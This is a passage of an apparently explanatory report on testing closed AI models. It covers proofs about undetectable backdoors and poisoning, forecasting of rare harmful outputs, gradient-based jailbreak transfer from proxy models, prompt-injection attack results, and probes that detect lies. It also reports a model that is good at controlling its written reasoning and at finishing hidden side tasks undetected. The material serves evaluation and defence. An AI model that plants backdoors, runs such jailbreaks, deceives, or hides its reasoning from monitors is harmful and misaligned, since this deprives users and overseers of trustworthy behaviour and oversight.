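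This result depends on the assumption that the evaluator can't compute $f$ even in the easy direction. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any $\pi$, compute $x = f(\pi)$ and submit the pair, which would set off the trigger. Srivastava states this assumption and says that the separation doesn't hold without it.

### What the theorems prove

The passive bound is sound and useful, but it nearly restates the sampling problem, which is that a test can't measure what a trigger does if its inputs never include the trigger. Srivastava also says that the proofs concern worst-case models built for the purpose and don't show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

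The adaptive bound is much weaker than it looks. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $L = 1$, it is 0.0000225. An evaluator who sent no queries and assumed the trigger didn't exist would be wrong by only 0.0001 on average. For any $\varepsilon$, the bound with $L = 1$ can't exceed $1/(16m)$, which is about 0.00006 for 1,000 queries, and it drops to zero once $m$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$.

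The random function hides the triggers from real users as well as from the evaluator. Users hit them with the same average probability $\varepsilon$, so the unsafe model does little harm on average. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that a large gap between testing and deployment requires someone with privileged information. An average risk of 0.0001 would still matter if each failure could kill thousands of people, but the theorem doesn't show that a careful adaptive evaluator would miss a large average risk.

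The cryptographic result does show this, though the cryptography may be unnecessary. If the evaluator can't compute $f$, a random 128-bit password would hide the trigger just as well. An evaluator who sent $10^{12}$ queries would have a probability below $10^{-26}$ of guessing the password, and this bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about one-way functions. (The trapdoor does make a stolen trigger less useful, since a matching $\pi$ works only with its own $x$, while a password works with any message.) In both versions the weights could help, because the model has to contain the password or $f$ to check for a trigger, and an evaluator who managed to extract either could build one.

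Srivastava's fourth result is supposed to show that access to the model's internals overcomes these limits. The evaluator has a probe, a classifier that examines the internals and guesses whether the trigger is active. Its quality $\gamma$ is 1 if it never errs and close to 0 if it is hardly better than chance. To estimate the deployment risk within an error $r$, with a probability of failure no greater than $h$, it is enough to collect

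$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{h}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. For a perfect probe and $r = h = 0.05$, that is about 39,500 of each.

But the definition of this evaluator also allows samples of deployment data, which the passive evaluator doesn't get. Once the evaluator has real inputs and can see whether each answer is harmful, the obvious method is to run the model on them and average the losses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Srivastava uses elsewhere in the paper, gives the number of samples required as

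$$\frac{\ln(2/h)}{2r^2}$$

With the same $r$ and $h$, this is about 738. Plain averaging uses no weights and no probe, and it needs less than a fiftieth of the theorem's 39,500 deployment samples. A tighter proof might reduce that number, since the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. Even so, the advantage over the passive evaluator comes from the deployment data, and the theorem doesn't show that the weights add anything.

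A probe could still be useful when nobody can observe the harm directly, for instance when an answer looks safe but does damage months later. The evaluator would have to know the probe's error rates, and measuring them requires examples with and without the trigger.

An evaluator who can't get the weights should ask for a sample of real traffic, or ask the developer to run agreed tests on it. A new model has no traffic yet, so the sample would have to come from its predecessor. Srivastava shows that this adds an error of at most $\tau L$, where $\tau$ measures how much the two distributions differ. If one query in fifty is of a new kind, the extra error is at most 0.02. This works for ordinary use, but past traffic can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

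### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptographers had studied a harder version of the problem, in which a dishonest trainer plants the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then sells applicants a way to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

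Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, which lets software check who sent a message. The modified classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Producing a valid signature requires the trainer's secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier will find an input on which the original and modified versions differ.

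Access to the weights helps less than one might hope. Someone who inspects them may notice the machinery that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide, but still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public half of the key. Seeing working triggers doesn't help to make new ones. A few rounds of further training won't reliably remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

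The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The trainer runs an honest training algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the initial random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered numbers from ordinary random ones. Its weakness is that anyone who sees one original input and its altered version can work out the change and apply it to any other input.

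Goldwasser and colleagues prove this stronger result for only two kinds of network, one based on random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden ReLU layer. Both are far simpler than a modern language model, whose developers train every layer at length after the random start. An evaluator can conclude that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding every backdoor, but the proofs give no reason to think that a particular frontier model has one.

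Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding bad examples to the training data, and the theory is more encouraging for this case. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn the rule by repeating the attacker's training with the same number of labelled examples. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

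Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. With an easy secret rule and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models recognised new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

The defender in these proofs has the weights and a supply of labelled triggers, and the triggers are often harder to obtain. In one set of experiments, Kaneko obtained them from the weights alone by searching for likely trigger words. This worked well when the trigger consisted of a few words and usually failed when ten particular words had to appear together. A query-only evaluator would have to wait for someone to report a working trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the trigger directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024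 with cryptographic circuits.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Evaluators can use queries to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, as well as to count passes and failures. A model that refuses a prompt once may give a harmful answer on the five-hundredth attempt, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces the forbidden behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

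The method comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For each prompt with elicitation probability $p$, Jones and colleagues calculate a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extremes. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

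Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The factor is two-thirds, and the forecast success rate is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A model that looked almost perfectly safe in a test of 1,000 prompts would then fail on the worst prompt in 100,000 about once in every sixty attempts.

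Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with Claude models that Anthropic has since superseded. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast of the worst prompt's probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average prompt. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

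In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities, not just its answers, to calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer in a single run. An evaluator who sees only answers has to sample each prompt many times, and an answer with a probability much below 1% will seldom appear in 100 samples. In a smaller experiment using only answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they took at least 100 samples for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. The forecasts were still accurate for the substances they tested, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

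The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions and describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. A developer can therefore use a forecast to estimate what a large volume of ordinary misuse will probably produce. The forecast gives little information about a determined attacker who keeps changing the prompt, and it can't account for a kind of jailbreak that none of the test prompts resembles.

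Several newer methods use fewer queries for the same precision. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws harmful answers more often than the model would give them and then corrects the estimate for the difference. On one set of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The correction requires the probability the model assigns to each answer, which a black-box evaluator doesn't have.

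*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of prompts, then searches near those for the worst tenth again, and so on. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. The method produced estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. By comparison, 200 random queries that find no failures rule out only failure rates above 1.5%.

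For those two models the rare behaviour was an extremely long answer. Length rises gradually, so each step of the search can select the prompts that come closer to the behaviour, but a refusal may provide much less information to guide the search. Eshra and colleagues drew the prompts from an artificial distribution they built with a second language model, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

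*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that, after an evaluator has found several kinds of failure, the next failure will be of a new kind. The limit stays valid whenever the evaluator stops testing, which is useful because the release date often determines when testing ends. Again, the limit covers only failures on the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

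### How much each answer gives away

The number of queries that an attack takes also depends on what comes back with each answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this in bits. They let $I$ be the information that one response gives about the attacker's target, such as a hidden system prompt or whether an attack will succeed. To get the error down to $\varepsilon$ (here the attacker's chance of failure), they argue that an attacker needs at least

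$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. For a 5% error the numerator is about 4.3 bits. If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the attacker needs about 430 queries, and if it leaks 0.1 bits, about 43.

The study tested jailbreaks on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, and also tried to extract system prompts and deleted knowledge from the open models. According to its summary, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. Its conclusion describes a drop from thousands of queries to tens for jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2,000 queries per attack. The models are also a generation or more old. The finding that attackers need fewer queries when they see more of the model's output is therefore more reliable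 than the size of the reduction.

Attacks that adapted to earlier responses needed fewer queries as more information leaked, almost exactly in inverse proportion. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request needed far more queries, and they didn't benefit from the logits because they didn't use them.

The proof has a gap for jailbreaks. Whether an attack succeeds is a yes-or-no fact, so it contains at most one bit. If a single response reveals it, then $I = 1$ and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of five for a 5% error. A jailbreaker also wants to cause a success, which is different from guessing whether one will occur. A slightly different form of the bound holds when the attacker wants to recover one of very many possible texts, such as a system prompt. For jailbreaks, though, the formula only describes a pattern that Kaneko and Baldwin observed in their experiments,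 and an evaluator can't use it to prove that an attacker needs some minimum number of queries.

If paying customers can see token probabilities or the model's reasoning but the evaluator sees only answers, the evaluator may need ten times as many queries as an attacker to find the same jailbreak. When planning a test, the evaluator should therefore ask for every signal that any customer receives.

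## Using a proxy model when the target's gradients are out of reach

Evaluators who can only query a closed model, the target, can still run transfer attacks. They search for attack prompts on a proxy, a model whose weights they have, and then try those prompts on the target. This method can find failures that random prompts would almost never trigger.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the proxies.
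2. Use gradients to search for prompts that make the proxies fail on one set of harmful requests.
3. Freeze the prompts, so that nobody edits them after seeing the target's answers. Keep a second set of requests that the search never used.
4. Send the frozen prompts to the target with the second set of requests, fixing the number of attempts in advance.
5. Send the same requests plainly, with the same number of attempts, and compare.

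Evaluators are most likely to skip the last step. A target that answers a plain harmful request 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of answering it at least once in ten attempts. An evaluator who didn't send the plain requests for comparison would credit those successes to the attack.

### Searching for a prompt with gradients

The best-known search method is still the 2023 one from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and tries to make the model begin its answer with a compliant opening, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

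$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This is the toy loss from the first section, extended from one word to a phrase. The phrase has to restate the request because a search for "Sure" alone might find a string that changes the subject, and the model would then say "Sure" to something harmless.

To shortlist token swaps, the search computes a slope $g_v$ at every position in the string for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly

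$$\Delta L \approx g_v - g_u$$

The estimate is crude because a swap is a large step. A swap with an estimated drop in loss of 0.6 might actually raise the loss by 0.1, while one with an estimated drop of 0.4 might lower it by 0.2. The search therefore runs the model on a sample of the swaps with the largest estimated drops, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and starts again. To find a string that works widely, it adds up the losses over several requests and proxies.

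In 2023 the method transferred well to some closed models. On 388 requests not used in the search, that year's GPT-4 complied with 8% of the plain requests, 13% when the prompt asked it to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and 34.5% when the prompt included the better of two strings found on the open model Vicuna. Trying several strings in turn raised this to 47%. On Claude 2 the same approach raised compliance only from zero to 2%.

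A longer search did not always help. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the proxies did not get worse. The string had become too specific to the proxies. An evaluator should therefore save prompts from several stages of the search, not just the one with the lowest loss.

More recent work casts doubt on how much the gradients contribute. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. The attacks hid instructions in text that the agent reads while doing another task. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, gradient-guided search succeeded in about 24% of attempts. A second method needs only queries and uses one language model to write the attacks and another to score them. It succeeded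 in about 45% of attempts and took less than half as long per attack. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's choice of tokens with random choices in part of the test, the search did at least as well (about 33% with random choices, against 25% with the gradient's).

These results show that an evaluator with a proxy should also run a gradient-free search on it, because the proxy's main advantage may be unlimited queries. The results come from one small model and a limited computing budget, so gradients may still be useful.

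### What makes a prompt transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, taking ten answers to each prompt. Two things predicted whether a prompt that worked on one model would work on another: the prompt's strength, meaning how harmful and useful the first model's answers were on average, and how similarly the two models represent ordinary text.

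To measure similarity, they recorded each model's activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. The score is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. In every highly similar pair, a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other well. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so a low score doesn't rule out transfer.

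An outside evaluator can't calculate the score for a closed target because the calculation requires the target's activations. The developer could calculate it for a list of candidate proxies and share only the score for each.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. They started from the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones:

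$$v = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a request produces activation $a$ on its own and $a'$ with an adversarial string attached, the string's push away from refusal is

$$a\cdot v - a'\cdot v$$

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 strings for each of four small, older open models and tested the strings on requests they were not designed for. Strings with a stronger push were more likely to work. With the other measured features at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by 3 to 37, depending on the model. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

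Nearly all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues studied transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few strings worked in the other direction for any pattern to appear. Rewarding the push during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 only slightly, from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. An evaluator limited to a few queries could still use the push on the proxy to decide which prompts to send first.

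Llama 3.2 was harder to break than Qwen, and strings that broke Llama worked on Qwen more often than strings that broke Qwen worked on Llama. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reran attacks that people had found in a public competition and reports the same asymmetry among much larger models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

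A proxy should therefore be hard to break, even though a search on it will find fewer successful prompts. This is a problem when the target is the most robust model available, because every proxy will be less robust.

### Choosing the proxy

| Proxy | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from the same developer | Probably shares training data and methods with the target | Some developers have never released one; it may be much smaller or older |
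| Unrelated open-weight model | Always available, and nobody has to give permission | Often transfers poorly to well-defended targets |
| Earlier checkpoint of the target, or the base model it came from | Started from the same weights | Usually only the developer can supply it; later safety training may have changed the behaviour under test |
| Copy trained on the target's answers | Moves closer to the target, using only harmless queries | Expensive, and contracts may forbid it |

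Models from the same developer can differ in ways that are hard to foresee. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, developing them on GPT-5-mini, then trying them unchanged on GPT-5. With one way of storing memories, the attacks worked 80% of the time on the smaller model and 70% on the larger. With another, they worked 85% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger. Both models were closed, so the study did not test gradient-based attacks, but it does show that an evaluator can't assume transfer measured in one setting will be similar in another.

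To compare related and unrelated targets, Hofer and colleagues took injections found using gradients that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded in 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen3 models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator who has to use unrelated proxies should use several. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attack on three open models and sent the resulting strings to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. The success rates were 22%, 20% and 1%, depending only on the proxy. The proxy's size may matter too. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks from weaker open models did not reliably work on stronger ones, and it recommends larger open models as proxies.

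An earlier checkpoint of the target remains a good proxy after ordinary fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open chat models on everyday tasks such as mathematics and coding, then searched for jailbreaks using only the originals. Prompts found on a fine-tuned model's own original transferred to it much better than prompts found on unrelated models. They also designed a stronger attack, and further training on human preferences reduced its success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

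Du and colleagues instead fine-tuned three open models to defeat such attacks, by steering the attacker's search towards useless strings or towards strings containing rare tokens that the developer can trace. Strings found on the original models had a success rate of zero on the defended versions, but they count an attack as successful only if it also escapes tracing, so a zero needn't mean that the model refused. One attack still drew harmful answers from the defended models in 30% of attempts, and tracing caught every one.

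An earlier model generation is a much weaker proxy than an earlier checkpoint of the target model. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks developed without gradients on one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12–34% of the time on that generation and 1–8% on the others. If the developer offers a checkpoint, the evaluator should ask what training, particularly safety training, came after it.

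The remaining option is to make a proxy by distillation. Angell and colleagues trained an open proxy model on an open target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on the proxy's own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. In the best of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks transferred better in all three pairs, even though they sent the target no harmful requests during the training.

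The targets in that experiment had at most 27 billion parameters, and the gain may not be the same on a frontier model. But the idea fits the 2023 results. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why strings found on Vicuna worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. The idea also implies that the companies accused of distilling American models may have better proxies than any evaluator.

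Leading developers' terms of service generally restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. A copy made only for testing might not count as a competing model, but evaluators shouldn't rely on their own interpretation of the terms. The evaluation agreement should permit the copy in writing and specify who may use it and when the evaluator must delete it.

### Trying the prompts on the target

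Measured transfer depends on which answers count as harmful, and a lenient standard can inflate it. The first version of the Gemma study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and by that standard 44–46% of attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3. When only harmful answers counted, the figure fell to 4.5–6.7%. Angell and colleagues also found that weak automatic graders greatly overestimated transfer.

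If the developer allows it, the evaluator should also run the frozen prompts twice, first with the target's classifiers off and then with them on. Suppose that 40 of 200 requests succeed with the classifiers off, and only two of those still succeed with them on. The prompts get past the model's refusals 20% of the time, and the classifiers block 95% of those successes. A single run with the classifiers on would have shown a 1% success rate, and the evaluator would not have learned that the refusals were weak. An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so the 20% rate is the relevant one for that attacker.

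Strings found with gradients often look like gibberish, so they can make filters seem more effective than they are. Du and colleagues tested a filter that rejects unnatural text. On Qwen 2.5, it cut the success rate of gradient-found strings from 28% to 4%, but left the rate for readable prompts from a different automated search unchanged at 61%. The frozen set therefore needs both gradient-found strings and readable prompts.

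Public results for gradient-found prompts on a 2026 frontier model with its classifiers confirmed to be on are hard to find, and the results above don't include any. When a transfer attack fails on a hosted model, the published success rate usually doesn't show whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Evaluators will probably have to measure this themselves.

### Letting the target's answers correct the proxy

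After testing the frozen set, the evaluator can use the target's answers to improve the search. In query-guided refinement, the evaluator sends the target a small batch of prompts, compares its answers with the proxy's, and trains the proxy a little further to reduce the differences. The next search uses gradients from the updated proxy. In a simpler version, the evaluator leaves the proxy unchanged and uses the target's answers to decide which prompts to keep and rewrite.

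Feedback from the target can make an attacker much more effective. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by rewarding it for writing prompt injections that work. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model since superseded, an early version succeeded within ten attempts on 6.1% of tests. After further training against that model, it reached 45%. An evaluator who stopped at the early version would have found less than a seventh as many failures as the later one did.

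The trained attacker then succeeded on 7.3% of tests against GPT-5.6-Sol, a more robust model from the same family. It had not trained against Sol because that would have cost too much. The low success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can't afford many queries to Sol, and is not an upper bound for one with a larger budget.

Refined prompts are no longer frozen, so the evaluator should report their results separately and test them on requests not used in the refinement. The evaluator should also report the number of queries, because evaluators usually have permission to send thousands of harmful prompts, while an attacker doing the same on a hosted model might lose the account after a few dozen.

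### Estimating how much the proxy misses

A successful transfer proves that the target has a weakness, provided the grading is right, but a failed one may mean only that the proxy was poor. Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed using smaller models' gradients succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts against GPT-5. Their query-only method, working directly on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in four tries on 30% of the 80 test cases. The transfer test alone would have made GPT-5 look much safer than it was.

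A failed transfer should reassure the evaluator more when the miss rate $m$ is low. The miss rate is the chance that transfer fails on a request for which the target does have a weakness. Transfer can't succeed where there is no weakness, so one failure multiplies the odds of a weakness by $m$. If the odds start even and $m = 0.2$, the probability of a weakness falls from 50% to 17%. If $m = 0.9$, it falls only to 47%, so the evaluator learns little from the failure.

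Nobody can measure $m$ on a target whose weights are unavailable, but an evaluator can estimate it on an open model that stands in for the target:

1. Pick an open-weight model and pretend that it is closed.
2. Run the whole transfer procedure against it, using the same proxies and the same number of attempts as in the real evaluation.
3. Attack it directly as well, with gradients and with every other method available.
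4. For each request, record which methods succeeded.

Let $T$ be the set of requests that transfer broke and $D$ the set that direct attacks broke. The estimate is

$$\hat m = 1 - \frac{|T|}{|D \cup T|}$$

Suppose direct attacks break 80 of 200 requests, and transfer breaks 30 of those 80 plus five others. Then 85 requests have a known weakness and transfer missed 50 of them, so $\hat m$ is 59%. With only 85 requests, the 95% range is about 48% to 69%. The true miss rate could be higher still, because the stand-in may have weaknesses that no method found.

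Data from Tan and colleagues show why the evaluator has to compare results request by request. They tested five fine-tuned variants of Llama 2 7B on 100 requests each, for 500 cases. Gradient search on the variants themselves broke 237 cases, while transferring strings found by gradient search on the original model broke 122. Transfer therefore missed at least 115 of the 237 (49%), and could have missed all of them if the two methods broke different cases. For Llama 3 8B, the totals were 174 and 62, so transfer missed at least 64%.

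Tan and colleagues also designed an attack that outperformed direct search. It uses several fine-tuned copies of the original model to learn which changes in the original's activations are associated with successful transfer. Without any access to the variant under attack, it broke 348 of the 500 Llama 2 cases. Simple transfer missed at least 65% of those 348. An evaluator who uses only one direct method in the third step will therefore make the proxy look better than it is.

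The choice of stand-in matters just as much. Suppose an evaluator of GPT-5 had used Qwen3-4B as the proxy and Qwen3-32B as the stand-in. Transfer to Qwen3-32B worked in 25–36% of attempts, so the proxy would have seemed adequate, and the near-total failure of transfer to GPT-5 would have looked like strong evidence of safety. The stand-in should be about as different from the proxy as the target is, which usually means it comes from a different developer, and about as hard to break as the target.

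Dividing the target's result by $1-\hat m$ corrects it for missed weaknesses only if the proxy misses the same share of them on the target as on the stand-in. Even with a good stand-in, the evaluator can't check that without the target's weights. If transfer breaks 3% of requests on the target and $\hat m$ is 59%, the corrected figure is about 7%. It is safer to report the 3% as a minimum, along with the miss rate and the name of the model on which the evaluator measured it.

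## What each added degree of access buys an evaluator

An evaluator who could work on the target model itself would not have to guess how much a proxy misses. Developers seldom grant full access at once, so evaluators have to choose what to ask for based on the question they need to answer.

| Access | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Did the model try and fail, hold back, or suspect a test? | The model may not write down what matters |
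| Token probabilities | How likely is a harmful answer that sampling would almost never produce? | Covers only the answers the evaluator thinks of scoring |
| Helpful-only version | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | May differ from the released model in other ways |
| Classifiers switched off | Does the model or the filter stop an attack? | Doesn't show what the model could do without its refusals |
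| Activations | Does the model represent something that its answers leave out? | Needs labelled examples or expensive tools, and readings can be wrong |
| Gradients | How easily could someone with the weights find a working attack? | Little evidence yet on frontier language models |
| Fine-tuning | Is an ability missing or only hidden? | Training can teach an ability as well as reveal it |

The table lists types of access roughly in order of how much of the model they expose, from least to most, but an evaluator doesn't need to get them in that order. For example, customers of a fine-tuning service can retrain a model without seeing its activations. Charnock and colleagues put written reasoning, helpful-only versions and switchable classifiers in AL1, their lowest level, so these should be the easiest to get.

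### Access that leaves the internals closed

A model that gives a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous virus may lack the right answer or may be withholding it. An evaluator can sometimes tell which from the model's written reasoning, provided they see the raw text and not a summary.

This evidence may be getting weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same weights with different safeguards, since superseded) lists Mythos 5.1 among the best models at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes both results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

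Token probabilities let an evaluator measure the likelihood of answers that are too rare to sample. Consider a harmful answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6 given the tokens before it. The whole answer has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about one in 27,000, so an evaluator who can only sample would need about 82,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with token probabilities can feed in the answer and calculate the same figure from a single run, provided the interface scores text the evaluator supplies and not only text the model generates. The figure is a lower bound on the chance of getting that harmful help, because the model can word it in many ways.

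A helpful-only version of a model lets an evaluator distinguish inability from refusal. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions on a weapons test and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly, it might be able to answer as few as 30 or as many as 90. Testing a version that attempts all 100 removes most of that uncertainty. Anthropic gives some outside testers versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. A helpful-only version was also useful in Anthropic's own test of automated influence campaigns, where that version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its manipulation risk scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

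Switching off the classifiers shows only how well the model's own refusals resist attacks. For example, an evaluator can run a transfer attack with and without the classifiers.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of access with an auditor's other resources. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing power it had. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the audit using only those resources. They measured computing power by the probe's number of parameters. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that did equally well, because these show when an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or a larger probe.

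| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
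| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

Deeper access did little to improve estimates of the fairness gap. It cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and looking at hidden layers is no substitute for sampling more outputs. If the predictions are yes or no, a simple estimate can have a standard error as large as 0.5 with two queries per group, but at most 0.1 with fifty.

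For manipulation, access mattered most. The simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the logit raised the score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

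In these tests, the activations came from the same wrong input as the false answer, so they didn't match the query. A developer who could invent matching activations would be harder to catch.

The lie detection task is closest to an evaluation of a frontier model. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

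Most of the gain came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 example conversations added 0.17 for probes without hidden layers and 0.06 for probes with them. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

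The averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so full access added much more on Mistral's model (0.21) than on Gemma (0.08). Mistral's model was also the only one on which deeper layers kept improving the score.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on kinds of lie absent from the training examples. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm chooses a different answer from its usual one, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes did best on that kind with token probabilities and slightly worse when hidden layers were added. More training conversations often made transfer worse too. The probes had probably learned to recognise the particular instruction to deceive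 more than deception in general.

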